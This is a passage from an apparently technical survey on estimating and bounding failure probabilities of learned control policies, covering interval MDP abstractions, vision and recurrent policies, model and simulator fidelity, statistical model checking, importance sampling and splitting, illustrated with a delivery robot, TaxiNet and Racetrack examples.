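A false alarm occurs when the bound is above the limit but the policy meets the limit. The bound looks the same as one for a policy that is too dangerous. In the robot example, an operator who saw only the bound of 0.05 couldn't tell whether the true crash probability was 0.0059 or 0.05.

False alarms can occur when a region includes states that the system never reaches, as in the example of the robot near the wall. They can also occur when the worst-case calculation combines states that can't follow one another. For example, it may place the system in the most dangerous corner of one region and then, a step later, in a corner of the next region that can't be reached from there.

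Separate ranges for separate transitions can cause the same problem. Suppose a gust has a 0.1 probability of blowing a drone into one of two dangerous regions, A or B, depending on the drone's exact position. Otherwise the drone ends up in a safe region, C or D. An interval MDP allows a probability between 0 and 0.1 for A and the same for B, so the worst case assigns 0.1 to each and doubles the risk to 0.2. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) proposes models that also limit the total probability of reaching a group of regions. Limiting A and B together to 0.1 brings the worst-case risk back to the correct value of 0.1.

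When the equations of motion are unknown, programs can build the ranges from samples. *DARSY* (2026) does this, but its abstraction is sound only at a stated confidence level. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes another source of false alarms in such models. The safety margins around the samples may be large enough to admit transitions that never appeared in the data.

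Splitting regions makes false alarms less likely but takes time. For the car, lowering φ from 0.5 to 0.33 with rectangles and merging cut the bound from 0.62 to 0.084, while the number of abstract states and the running time nearly tripled. The tighter bound justifies the extra time here, but splitting becomes less worthwhile as the number of variables grows. Halving the width of each region in every dimension multiplies the number of regions by 4 for a pendulum with two variables, by 16 for a cart with four, and by 4,096 for a system with twelve.

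Programs therefore try to split only where it matters, but deciding where also takes time. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), current algorithms build either small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly.

### Progress since 2022

Tools for analysing a single decision of a network have improved considerably. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, tools that pass bounds through the network layer by layer handled large numbers of checks better than exact solvers, and α,β-CROWN was among the best. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to treat the network and the equations of motion as one function and compute a region that contains every possible next state. This method works for policies that output a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, whereas Bacci and Parker's methods need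 a policy that chooses from a short list of actions.

MOSAIC's second step requires finding all the states in which a network picks a given action. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method needed 6,352 seconds to do this for a small aircraft collision-avoidance network. A newer program, PREMAP, found 91% of these states in 13 seconds without including any wrong ones. For a lunar lander, it found 75% in 85 seconds. A sound abstraction could use such results if it allowed for the network either picking or not picking the action in each remaining state.

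Increases in state dimensions and deadlines are harder to measure because verification over many steps has no standard benchmarks. Manganaris and colleagues found that methods which follow regions of states through time had mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as drones and simplified cars. These systems are more complicated than a pendulum, but the methods need highly accurate models without randomness. Marzari and colleagues still regard scalability as the main obstacle, and the excess size of the regions still grows with the number of steps.

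*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by working forwards from the starting states and backwards from a target region. In principle, each calculation then covers fewer steps, so less error builds up. The paper reports better performance but also notes that the most precise methods scale poorly.

Most of this newer work checks whether a failure is possible at all. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for instance, represents disturbances as a set of permitted values without probabilities. If such a method proves that no unsafe state is reachable, the failure probability is zero. If a failure is possible, calculating a useful bound on its probability still requires a model with probabilities. The better network tools speed up only part of that calculation.

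Developers can also choose a policy that is easier to analyse. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses policies that divide their inputs into a finite number of cells and act the same way throughout each cell. A program can then look up the action for a cell instead of bounding a network's activity over a continuous region. Earlier work found that one type of these policies performed about as well as ordinary networks on difficult tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid, but that doesn't mean the humanoid's policy has been verified. This approach also can't help with an ordinary network that is already trained.

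Certificates avoid dividing the state space into regions. A barrier function, one kind of certificate, assigns every state a number that is negative for all the starting states and positive for the unsafe ones. If the policy can never move the system from a negative value to a positive one, the system stays safe indefinitely. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* presents certificates as a possible way to avoid state explosion. But Marzari and colleagues argue that certificates only shift the work of verification, because somebody still has to find a suitable function, usually by training another neural network, and then prove that it has the required property in every relevant state.

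### Policies that use cameras or memory

All the methods above assume that the policy's input is the state itself, such as a distance and a speed. If the policy drives from camera images, a sound abstraction must account for every image the camera could produce in a region of states, and no simple equation describes those images.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a neural network that turns each state into an image. A program can pass bounds through this network and then through the policy. Earlier work used image generators with an extra random input, which varied the images in ways unrelated to the system's state and made the regions larger, so the newer version removes that input. Its tests covered braking in CARLA and three simple control tasks, including the pendulum and the cart. The guarantee applies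 to the generated images, so it carries over to a real camera only if the generated images are close enough to the real ones.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses a model that tracks both the true state and the vision system's estimate of it, and builds an interval MDP from data without generating images. This suits systems that first estimate quantities such as distance and then act on them, but not a network that goes directly from pixels to steering.

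A recurrent policy has a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory and that the network updates at every step. The action depends on the hidden state as well as the current observation, so a sound abstraction has to cover every hidden state that can occur. Boxes work badly for this because the numbers are closely related, and most combinations inside a box can't result from any real sequence of observations.

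*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) examines a policy that moves through a 4 × 4 grid with obstacles and has only four numbers in its memory. The policy picked an undesired action in 23.9% of hidden states drawn at random from the full range, compared with 1.4% of those that can occur. These percentages are shares of hidden states, not failure probabilities, but they show how many false alarms an abstraction could produce if it included states that cannot occur.

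Calculating the share exactly becomes too slow as the problem grows. A method based on linear approximations took under four minutes with four numbers in memory and more than 17 minutes with eight, on a larger grid. With twelve, on a still larger grid, it didn't finish within 45 minutes. Marzari and Marchesini also prove that the exact problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They therefore estimate the share from samples, which gives a result with a stated error and confidence instead of a sound bound.

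Transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, pose a similar problem because they can use a history of varying length. They also contain operations that don't fit the on/off description of neurons used in mixed-integer programming. Manganaris and colleagues note that the most capable robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, while many verification tools accept only fairly small networks without memory. Researchers have begun to extend the tools to transformers, but the methods described here are still far from giving a sound failure bound for a vision-language-action model.

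## How far models and simulators match the real system

The guarantees described so far assume that the system's equations and probabilities are known. For a real robot or aircraft, these have to come from physics, recorded data or a simulator, any of which can be wrong. Simulation-based search has the same weakness, because both methods examine an approximation of the real system.

### Models estimated from recorded runs

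If nobody knows the transition probabilities, an engineer can estimate them from recorded runs, as Le and colleagues do for the model they check. The engineer groups similar states, counts the transitions between groups and computes

P̂(s, s′) = n(s, s′) / n(s),

where n(s) is the number of times the system left s in the records, and n(s, s′) is the number of those times it went to s′. A transition that never appears in the records gets an estimated probability of zero.

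Suppose the delivery robot's operator has records of 20,000 summer trips, all on clear paths, with 20 crashes. In a chain estimated from these records, the path is always clear and the robot crashes with probability 0.001 per trip. A model checker correctly computes that this chain meets a limit of 0.005. But the real robot also drives on ice, which raises its overall crash probability to 0.0059, above the limit.

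More summer trips would make the estimate of 0.001 more precise but no closer to 0.0059, because the error comes from when the operator recorded the trips. Even a random sample of 50 trips from the whole year would have only a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of including none with ice.

This is a missed failure, whereas sound abstractions produce false alarms. The bound of 0.05 for the robot's merged path greatly overestimated the risk, which is the safer error. A false alarm may lead the operator to waste weeks improving a policy that was already good enough. With a missed failure, the operator sends out a robot that is more dangerous than the limit allows, and nothing in the result shows it. Using more computing to split regions can reduce false alarms, but it can't reveal ice that is missing from the records.

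Records also depend on the policy that produced them. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained mainly in one corridor and then discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the data contain nothing about the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange suggests that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified. This could work for the shortcut, because a program can count how often the robot has been there. It would not help the delivery robot's operator, because those records contain 20,000 visits to the path but no variable for ice.

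### Learned models with a bound on their error

Counting transitions requires grouping states sensibly, which is hard for a system with many continuous variables. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) trains neural networks to choose the groups and bounds the error of the resulting model. An encoder turns each state into a code of 9 to 16 bits, which allows between 512 and 65,536 abstract states. Other networks learn the transition probabilities between codes. The method also trains a simplified copy of the policy, called the distilled policy, which takes only the code as input. A model checker can then examine the distilled policy in the learned model, even if the equations of motion are unknown.

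The bound applies to a discounted failure probability, in which a failure at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 100 counts as about 0.37. The error measure is the transition loss, L. For each state that the distilled policy visits in the original environment, it compares the true probabilities of the next code with the model's probabilities. The error for that state is the largest difference for any set of next codes, and L is the average over all visited states. The average gap between the true and the modelled discounted failure probability is then at most

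γ · L / (1 − γ).

When γ = 0.99, L is multiplied by 99 because the model's errors at each step can add up over roughly 100 steps.

The bound also depends on several assumptions. The environment must be ergodic, meaning that the system keeps returning to the same states with stable long-run frequencies. Tasks that restart after every run are ergodic. A safe state and an unsafe one must never share a code, so the method reserves some of the bits for labels such as "unsafe". The bound holds only for the distilled policy, so the operator would have to use it instead of the original policy. In the experiments, the distilled policy eventually earned about as much reward as the original.

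A learned model can have a small average error but a large error in a rare situation. Suppose it gives the icy path the same crash probability as the clear one. The error is 0.049 on ice and zero on the clear path. Since the icy path accounts for a tenth of trips, the average error is 0.1 × 0.049 = 0.0049. The model therefore predicts an overall crash probability of 0.001, when the true probability is 0.0059.

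Delgrange and colleagues estimate the loss by running the distilled policy. At each step, they subtract from 1 the probability that the model gave to the code that came next. By their formula, about 33,400 steps are enough for an accuracy of 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. But this estimate can be much higher than the true loss if the environment involves chance. If the robot's model has exactly the right probabilities for a clear and an icy path, the true loss is zero, but the estimate for the first step averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

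In the 2021 experiments, the estimated loss was between 0.2 and 0.6 in most cases. The paper presents these values as the bound itself, but the formula for the bound multiplies them by γ / (1 − γ). *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) improved the training method, which now reduces the loss directly and is up to ten times faster. The table gives the 2023 results for γ = 0.99, and its last column applies the formula to the reported losses.

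| Task | Abstract states | Discounted failure probability in the model | Estimated loss | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.032 | 0.40 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0 | 0.38 | 37.9 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.002 | 0.65 | 64.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 0.070 | 0.13 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.54 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so these bounds don't narrow down the true failure probabilities. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.01 would require a loss of about 0.0001.

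The models may be much more accurate than their bounds suggest. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the discounted reward each model predicted with the reward the distilled policy earned. The gap was 0.04 for Lunar Lander and at most 4.3 for the other tasks. But a model can predict reward well and still be wrong about rare failures. The "original environment" in all five tasks was also a simulator, so even a tight bound would have limited the model's error relative to that simulator, not to a real machine.

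### Replacing a camera and its network with a table of errors

If a vision network only estimates the system's position and a simple rule then does the steering, the modeller can leave out the images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. A run counts as a failure if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

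Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the distance into five ranges and the heading into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answers, and counted how often it chose each range. These are the results for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Estimate: left | Estimate: straight | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
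| Right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

The model replaces the camera and the network with this table and a similar one for the distance. At each step, it picks an estimated heading at random, using the probabilities in the row for the true heading, and does the same for the distance. The controller's rule turns the two estimates into an action, and a simple description of the aircraft's motion gives its next position.

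Suppose the aircraft is at the far left of the taxiway and heading further left. TaxiNet classifies the far left as the centre with probability 0.382 and a left heading as straight with probability 0.043. If it makes both errors, the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The model multiplies the two probabilities to get 0.016. This assumes that the errors are independent, which Păsăreanu and colleagues describe as a simplification. If every image with the heading error also had the position error, the probability of both would be 0.043.

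The size of the tables depends on the number of ranges, not the size of the network, so the model stays small even though TaxiNet has 24 layers. On a laptop, the PRISM model checker computed a failure probability over 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

A table mainly loses the connection between successive images. The method assumes that every image is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. In practice, the camera takes pictures in quick succession, in the same light and with the same dirt on the lens, so an error in one image is likely to recur in the next.

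A table that draws a new error at every step can underestimate or overestimate the probability of failure. Suppose low sun affects 10% of runs and makes the network misjudge the aircraft's position throughout each of them. If the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three wrong estimates in a row, the true failure probability is 0.1, but the table gives only 0.1³ = 0.001 for any three consecutive steps. If a single wrong estimate is enough, the true probability is still 0.1, but the table gives 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96, over 30 steps.

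The same assumption, that images are independent, affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added. A program checks the network's internal activity for patterns that suggest an error, and if it finds one, the system takes another picture. About 82% of the images passed this check, and the heading was correct for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. If ten pictures in a row fail, the system aborts. If the images are independent, the probability of this is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the lens is dirty, all ten pictures may fail for the same reason.

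*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses part of the problem by dividing the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones, with a separate table for each. The model can then use the dark table for a whole run, so the effect of the light persists. The paper compares this with a pooled version that draws new lighting conditions at every step. Separate tables help only with the conditions someone has thought to separate, so dirt on the lens would need its own tables.

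The numbers in the tables are also estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the failure probability, but couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours. They also ignored transitions that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but that result is still compatible with an error probability of up to 0.0014 at 95% confidence, so it is a mistake to treat the probability as zero.

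*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) keeps the images instead. It compares the starting positions from which an aircraft guided by TaxiNet fails with those from which it would fail even with perfect vision. The vision network caused additional failures mainly near the left and right edges of the runway. The error tables show the same weakness, with TaxiNet estimating the position correctly in 84% of images from the centre but only 25% from the far left and 36% from the far right. Errors also persist because an aircraft near the edge keeps receiving images that the network often misjudges.

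A third approach is to calculate what the camera can see. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, work out how each object in a scene, such as one link of a robot arm, moves across the picture as the state changes. They then derive limits on every pixel that hold for a whole region of states, which learned image generators can't guarantee. But the tests covered simple control tasks such as the pendulum, and rain on a lens would be much harder to describe this way.

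### Where simulators go wrong

A driving simulator needs no error table, because the policy can react to simulated camera images step by step. But the simulator's physics may be wrong. A braking car needs a distance of v² / (2μg) to stop, where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 15 metres per second, that is about 16 metres with μ = 0.7, a plausible value for a dry road, and 29 metres with μ = 0.4 on a wet one. If the car starts braking 20 metres from an obstacle and the simulator always uses 0.7, the car stops in every simulated run, but the real car will crash on the wet road. Using 0.4 for all roads would instead produce simulated crashes on dry roads, where the real car would stop in time.

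A fuzzer can increase the number of such false failures, because it favours inputs that seem likely to lead to failure, whether the cause is a bad decision by the policy or an error in the simulated physics. If the simulator miscalculates collisions at certain angles, the fuzzer may keep testing those angles.

Some simulators also give different results when a tester repeats a run with the same input and random seed. This can happen when the simulator and the policy run as separate programs and their relative timing depends on how busy the computer is. If a crash recurs in only one of ten repeats, the policy may have a real weakness that appears when an image arrives late. Real systems have delays too, so the tester shouldn't dismiss the crash. But the 10% rate may reflect the load on the test computer more than how often the robot would crash.

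Other real failures can't occur in the simulator because it doesn't model their causes. For example, if it leaves out loose wheels or weak batteries, no number of test runs can produce the crashes they cause.

### Checking simulated results on hardware

A tester can measure how well simulated failures match real ones by repeating simulated failures on the real machine and counting how many recur, or by counting how many of the real machine's failures the simulator reproduces. These two measures can give very different results. For example, if the delivery robot's simulator has no ice but is otherwise perfect, every crash it produces is realistic, but it misses all the crashes on ice, which make up 85% of the real ones (0.0050 of 0.0059).

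Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, compare whole policies in simulation and on hardware. Their program trains a policy for a region of starting states, checks it with random simulated runs from that region, and then enlarges the region. The runs include random disturbances, which can represent pushes, sensor noise and errors in the model. The program produces a policy and a region of starting states from which, with a stated confidence, the probability of breaking a requirement is below a chosen limit.

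For a cart balancing a pole, the final region was 6 times as large as one certified mathematically, and for a quadrotor drone it was 224 times as large. If these figures refer to volume and the drone has the usual twelve state variables, the drone's region is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction as the certified one, which is about the same as for the cart, which has four state variables.

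Curcio and colleagues then tested policies on a real cart and a real drone, in normal conditions and under severe disturbances. They report that their policies outperformed the alternatives and that a large verified region was essential for success on the hardware. They therefore propose using the region's size to help judge whether a policy is ready for use.

This suggests that the simulators were useful for ranking policies on these two machines. Confirming the failure probabilities would require many more real runs. The study tested on the hardware only policies that had a mathematical or statistical guarantee, so it couldn't show how often a policy that fails in simulation would have worked on the real machine.

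### Is fidelity mainly a problem for model checking?

In one sense, fidelity is a bigger problem for model checking than for simulation. The TaxiNet model has 15 combinations of position and heading, and it ignores the aircraft's speed. CARLA can simulate a hundred vehicles and supply a camera image at every step. It also runs the policy itself rather than a distilled copy or a table of its errors. If failures depend on details such as glare that lasts for several seconds, a search in a good simulator can find crashes that don't exist in the smaller model.

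Small errors accumulate in both models and simulators. Suppose that at each step, the real system departs from the model or simulator with probability at most η. Over k steps, the true failure probability can then differ from the calculated one by up to k · η. This applies whether the probability was calculated with a model checker or estimated from simulated runs. For the two-legged robot in the fuzzing experiments, which walked for 300 steps, an η of 0.0001 would allow a difference of 3 percentage points, almost twice the 1.6% failure rate measured in the simulator.

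Small models also make it easier to find and test doubtful assumptions. The TaxiNet model fits in about 125 lines of code, so an expert can spot a doubtful number, change it and get a new result in a fraction of a second. In the earlier example, doubling the delivery robot's crash risk on ice breaks the limit of 0.01, so the operator knows to measure that risk most carefully. In CARLA, a tester would have to repeat a 12-hour search for each doubtful friction value, and few testers know all the assumptions in the simulator's code.

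A detailed simulator usually leaves out less of the real system than the model used for model checking, but each method's results apply only to its own model. The results differ in how easy they are to check on the real system. If a search finds a crash that happens every time in the simulator, one real trial can show whether it also happens on the machine, provided the trial is safe. Confirming a failure probability of 0.01 computed by a model checker takes hundreds of real runs.

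## Estimating failure probability by random sampling

A tester can also use a simulator to estimate the probability of failure, by drawing runs at random instead of searching for failures. Researchers call this statistical model checking. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a popular alternative for models too large for exact computation. The tester fixes the policy, samples all other choices at random, simulates n independent runs and counts the failures. The share of runs that fail, p̂, estimates the true failure probability p.

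The estimate comes with an error ε and a confidence 1 − δ. Klauck (2022), in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, gives the usual guarantee:

P(|p̂ − p| > ε) < δ.

With an error bound of 0.01 and 95% confidence, fewer than 5% of repetitions of this procedure would give an estimate more than 0.01 from the true value.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages of independent results, gives a number of runs that is always sufficient:

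n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is ln(40) / 0.0002 = 18,444.4, so the tester needs 18,445 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Raising the confidence adds far fewer, and 99.9% confidence with the same error of 0.01 takes 38,005 runs.

An error of 0.01 is too large for the delivery robot, whose crash probability is only 0.0059. For an error of 0.001, Hoeffding's formula requires about 1.84 million runs. This is far more than necessary, because the formula allows for the worst case, a failure probability of 0.5, where results vary most. This robot's results vary little because almost every run passes, so about 22,500 runs would be enough by the usual normal approximation.

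### Runs without a failure

If all n runs pass, a simpler rule applies. A policy with failure probability ε passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Once this is below δ, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability is at most ε. The number of runs needed is

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε).

At 95% confidence, 2,995 runs without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand, and about three million support a rate below one in a million. The same formula gives the number of runs needed to find a failure. The robot's operator needs 507 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

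A policy that meets its limit can easily fail this test. The operator needs 299 runs without a crash to support the robot's limit of 0.01, but a robot with a crash probability of 0.0059 has only a 17% chance of completing them all. A test that tolerates some crashes needs roughly 4,000 runs to have a 90% chance of confirming that this robot meets the limit. The closer the true crash probability is to the limit, the more runs the operator needs.

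The operator also has to choose the number of runs in advance or use a method designed for stopping early, because adding runs until the result looks good makes the stated confidence wrong.

Testing many policies causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer tests 20 policies, all slightly too dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To address this, D'Argenio and colleagues divide the permitted error probability among the tests. With 20 tests, each is allowed an error probability of 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which raises the number of failure-free runs needed to support a failure probability of at most one in a thousand from 2,995 to 5,989.

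In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) use the zero-failure rule during training. Their program trains a policy on a set of scenarios until the policy handles them all, then tests it on new random ones. If the policy fails, the program adds the failing scenarios to the set and trains again. A policy that passes gets the same kind of statistical certificate as the cart and drone policies described earlier.

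The paper says that its policy for a simulated humanoid guarantees that the robot never falls, whatever its initial state. This claim is stronger than the certificate supports, because the certificate allows a probability of falling of up to ε.

### Large models and rare failures

Neither formula contains the number of states, so adding forty yes-or-no facts to the robot's model doesn't change the number of runs required, though it can make exact checking infeasible. The program also needs no more memory as the state space grows, because it handles one run at a time. According to D'Argenio and colleagues, statistical model checking easily handles models with billions of states. A larger model can still take longer to check if each run has more steps or each step takes more computation.

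Rare failures are the main difficulty for random sampling. The next table gives the number of runs without a failure needed to support an upper limit on the failure probability, and the number of runs needed to estimate a probability of that size to within 10% of its value, both at 95% confidence. The last column uses the normal approximation.

| Failure probability | Clean runs to support it as a limit | Runs to estimate it to within 10% |
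|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 38,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 384,000 |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 384 million |

At the random-testing speeds reported earlier, three million runs would take about 81 hours on BipedalWalker and 21 months on CARLA. Testing on real roads is even slower. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a manufacturer that wants reasonable confidence that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles. The manufacturer would have to drive the car at least 100 million miles, and by the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without a crash.

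### Choices without a probability

Simulating a run requires a probability for each event, but some models leave choices open. For example, a model may allow a forklift driver to turn left or right without giving a probability for either. A model checker can compute the worst case over all such choices, while a simulator has to pick one option each time.

D'Argenio and colleagues point out that many tools pick uniformly at random among the available options without telling the user. Suppose the forklift passes ten two-way junctions and hits the robot only after one particular sequence of turns. With uniform choices, the simulated collision probability is 1/1,024, or about 0.001, but the actual probability is 1 if the driver always takes that route.

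Programs can also test many rules for making the open choices. In the method that D'Argenio and colleagues use, each rule is a 32-bit number. At every open choice, a hash function combines this number with the current state to produce a new number, which determines the choice. The program can therefore try a huge number of rules without storing a table for any of them. If the robot crashes in 30% of runs under one rule, the worst-case probability is at least about 0.3. But the program may have missed a worse rule, so it can't give an upper bound on the worst case.

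### Deep statistical model checking on Racetrack

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to neural-network policies. Its program simulates an MDP and gets an action from the network at every step. Like COOL-MC, it uses only the network's output.

The tests used Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game in which a car drives across a grid from a start line to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the policy changes the car's horizontal and vertical speeds by −1, 0 or +1 each, which gives nine actions. Each action fails with probability 0.2, leaving the car's velocity unchanged, to imitate a slippery road. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Their inputs were the car's exact position and velocity, and its distances to the walls and the goal.

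The program estimated the probability of crashing and of reaching the goal from every square on three maps, with the car always starting at rest and an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The results form a heat map that shows where the policy is dangerous. Klauck reports crash probabilities mostly below 0.1 on two of the maps, but above 0.25 over large areas of the third, a ring.

The heat maps also revealed problems that the training results did not show. On the larger of the two safer maps, average reward rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, but the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. On the ring, a policy trained only from the start line happened to find the goal by the lower route and never learned to use the upper part. Starting the training runs from random squares fixed this.

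Klauck then raised the probability of a failed action from 0.2 to 0.5 without retraining the network, and used an exact model checker to compute the best possible result on the same map. The network came close to that result only near the goal. Elsewhere, a better policy would have reached the goal more often, so the slippery road explains only part of the network's poor performance there.

Small differences on the heat maps are unreliable because the estimates may be off by 0.01. The maps still use separate colours for crash probabilities below 0.002 and between 0.002 and 0.01. The 95% confidence also applies to each square separately, so up to about one square in twenty could have a larger error.

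To test how the method scales, Klauck divided each square of one map into as many as 25 smaller ones, which gave the largest version almost 150 million states. The number of runs needed per starting square barely increased, but the runs became longer, so the time per square grew roughly in proportion to the map's length and width in squares. Checking every square took far longer because there were more of them. The scaling study used 114,129 hours of processing time.

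The checking time also depended on how well the policy was trained. Badly trained policies were quick to check because they almost always crashed, and well-trained ones were quick because they almost always reached the goal. Policies in between took longest because their results varied more, so the program needed more runs to reach the same error.

Racetrack is much simpler than real driving. It has no other traffic, and the policy receives the car's exact position. Gros and colleagues leave policies based on camera images to future work.

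### Why a fuzzer's crashes can't simply be averaged

If the robot's operator runs every test on ice, about 5% of the tests end in a crash, although the real rate is 0.59%.

Reweighting corrects for this. The weight of a test is the probability of its conditions in normal use divided by their probability in testing. In tests run only on ice, the icy path has a weight of 0.1 / 1 = 0.1, which turns the 5% into 0.5%. This is the correct contribution from ice, but the 0.09% from clear paths is missing. Reweighting cannot account for crashes in conditions that the operator never tested.

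The operator therefore has to include some clear paths. The table shows the expected result of 10,000 tests, 90% of them on ice.

| Path | Share in use | Share in tests | Weight | Crashes | Crashes × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.111 | 450 | 50 |
| Clear | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The weighted crashes add up to 59. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.0059, the true rate.

A fuzzer's results are harder to correct. With a program like MDPFuzz, the probability of choosing a particular input depends on everything that happened earlier in the search. Without that probability, the tester can't calculate the weights. The fuzzer may also have had no chance of reaching some dangerous inputs.

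### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the deliberate use of this correction. The tester favours dangerous conditions, with known probabilities, and reweights the results. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) · C(xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / Q(x),

where P(x) is the probability of condition x in use, Q(x) is its probability in testing, and C is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average for any choice of Q that gives every condition in which the policy can fail some chance of being tested.

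A poor choice of Q can make the estimate less precise than ordinary random sampling. In the example with 90% of tests on ice, the operator expects 451 crashes instead of 59, but the estimate depends heavily on the single crash expected on a clear path. If no such crash occurs, the estimate falls from 0.0059 to 0.0050, and if two occur, it rises to 0.0068. This test plan needs about 47% more runs than ordinary random sampling for the same precision.

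Uesato and colleagues give the best sampling distribution for a tester who controls the starting conditions and leaves the rest to chance. The tester should choose condition x with probability Q(x) proportional to P(x) · √f(x), where P(x) is the probability of x in normal operation and f(x) is the probability of failure under x. For the robot, this product is 0.1 × √0.05 = 0.022 for ice and 0.9 × √0.001 = 0.028 for clear paths, so 44% of the tests should be on ice. The tester then needs less than half as many runs as with random sampling to estimate the failure probability equally precisely.

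Nobody knows f in advance, and it is hard to learn from the finished policy because failures are so rare. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict failures from runs of earlier, weaker versions of the policy, which had failed more often. Their program draws a starting condition x at random and uses it with probability √f(x), where f(x) is the network's estimate. Otherwise, it draws another. It then weights each failure to correct for this uneven sampling.

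The experiments used a simulated racing car, where a failure was a collision with a wall, and a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. The median humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000 runs. Even with as many test runs as the policy had in training, nearly 300,000, a tester would have had less than a 95% chance of seeing it fall.

| Task and goal | Random sampling | With the predictor | Reduction |
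|---|---|---|---|
| Car: find one failure | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |
| Car: estimate the failure rate | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

The figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies. For the failure rate, the table gives the number of runs needed for the estimate to fall between a third and three times the true value 95% of the time.

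The predictor saved far more runs in finding a failure than in estimating the failure rate. One dangerous starting position is enough to find a failure, but a reliable estimate has to cover all the ways the policy fails.

The method also helped to choose between policies. Of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, 36 never failed under random sampling, so random sampling could not rank those 36. The policy selected with the predictor failed less than a third as often as the one selected by random sampling.

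The predictor works only if the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final policy. If it wrongly rates a dangerous situation as safe, the program will rarely test it, and the estimate will often be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random sampling, and using the estimate from that sampling if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random sampling alone.

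### Splitting

Splitting is another way to estimate the probability of rare failures. It divides the route to failure into stages, such as coming within 4 metres of an obstacle, then 2 metres, then 1 metre, then hitting it. The program simulates many runs and saves the state of each one that reaches the first stage. It then starts new runs from these saved states, records how many reach the second stage, and repeats the process for each remaining stage. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that reach the next stage at each step.

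Suppose a tenth of the runs get through each of six stages. The failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the program needs 6,000 runs, and in the ideal case the typical error is about 23% of the true value. With 6,000 ordinary random runs, the chance of seeing even one failure would be only 0.6%.

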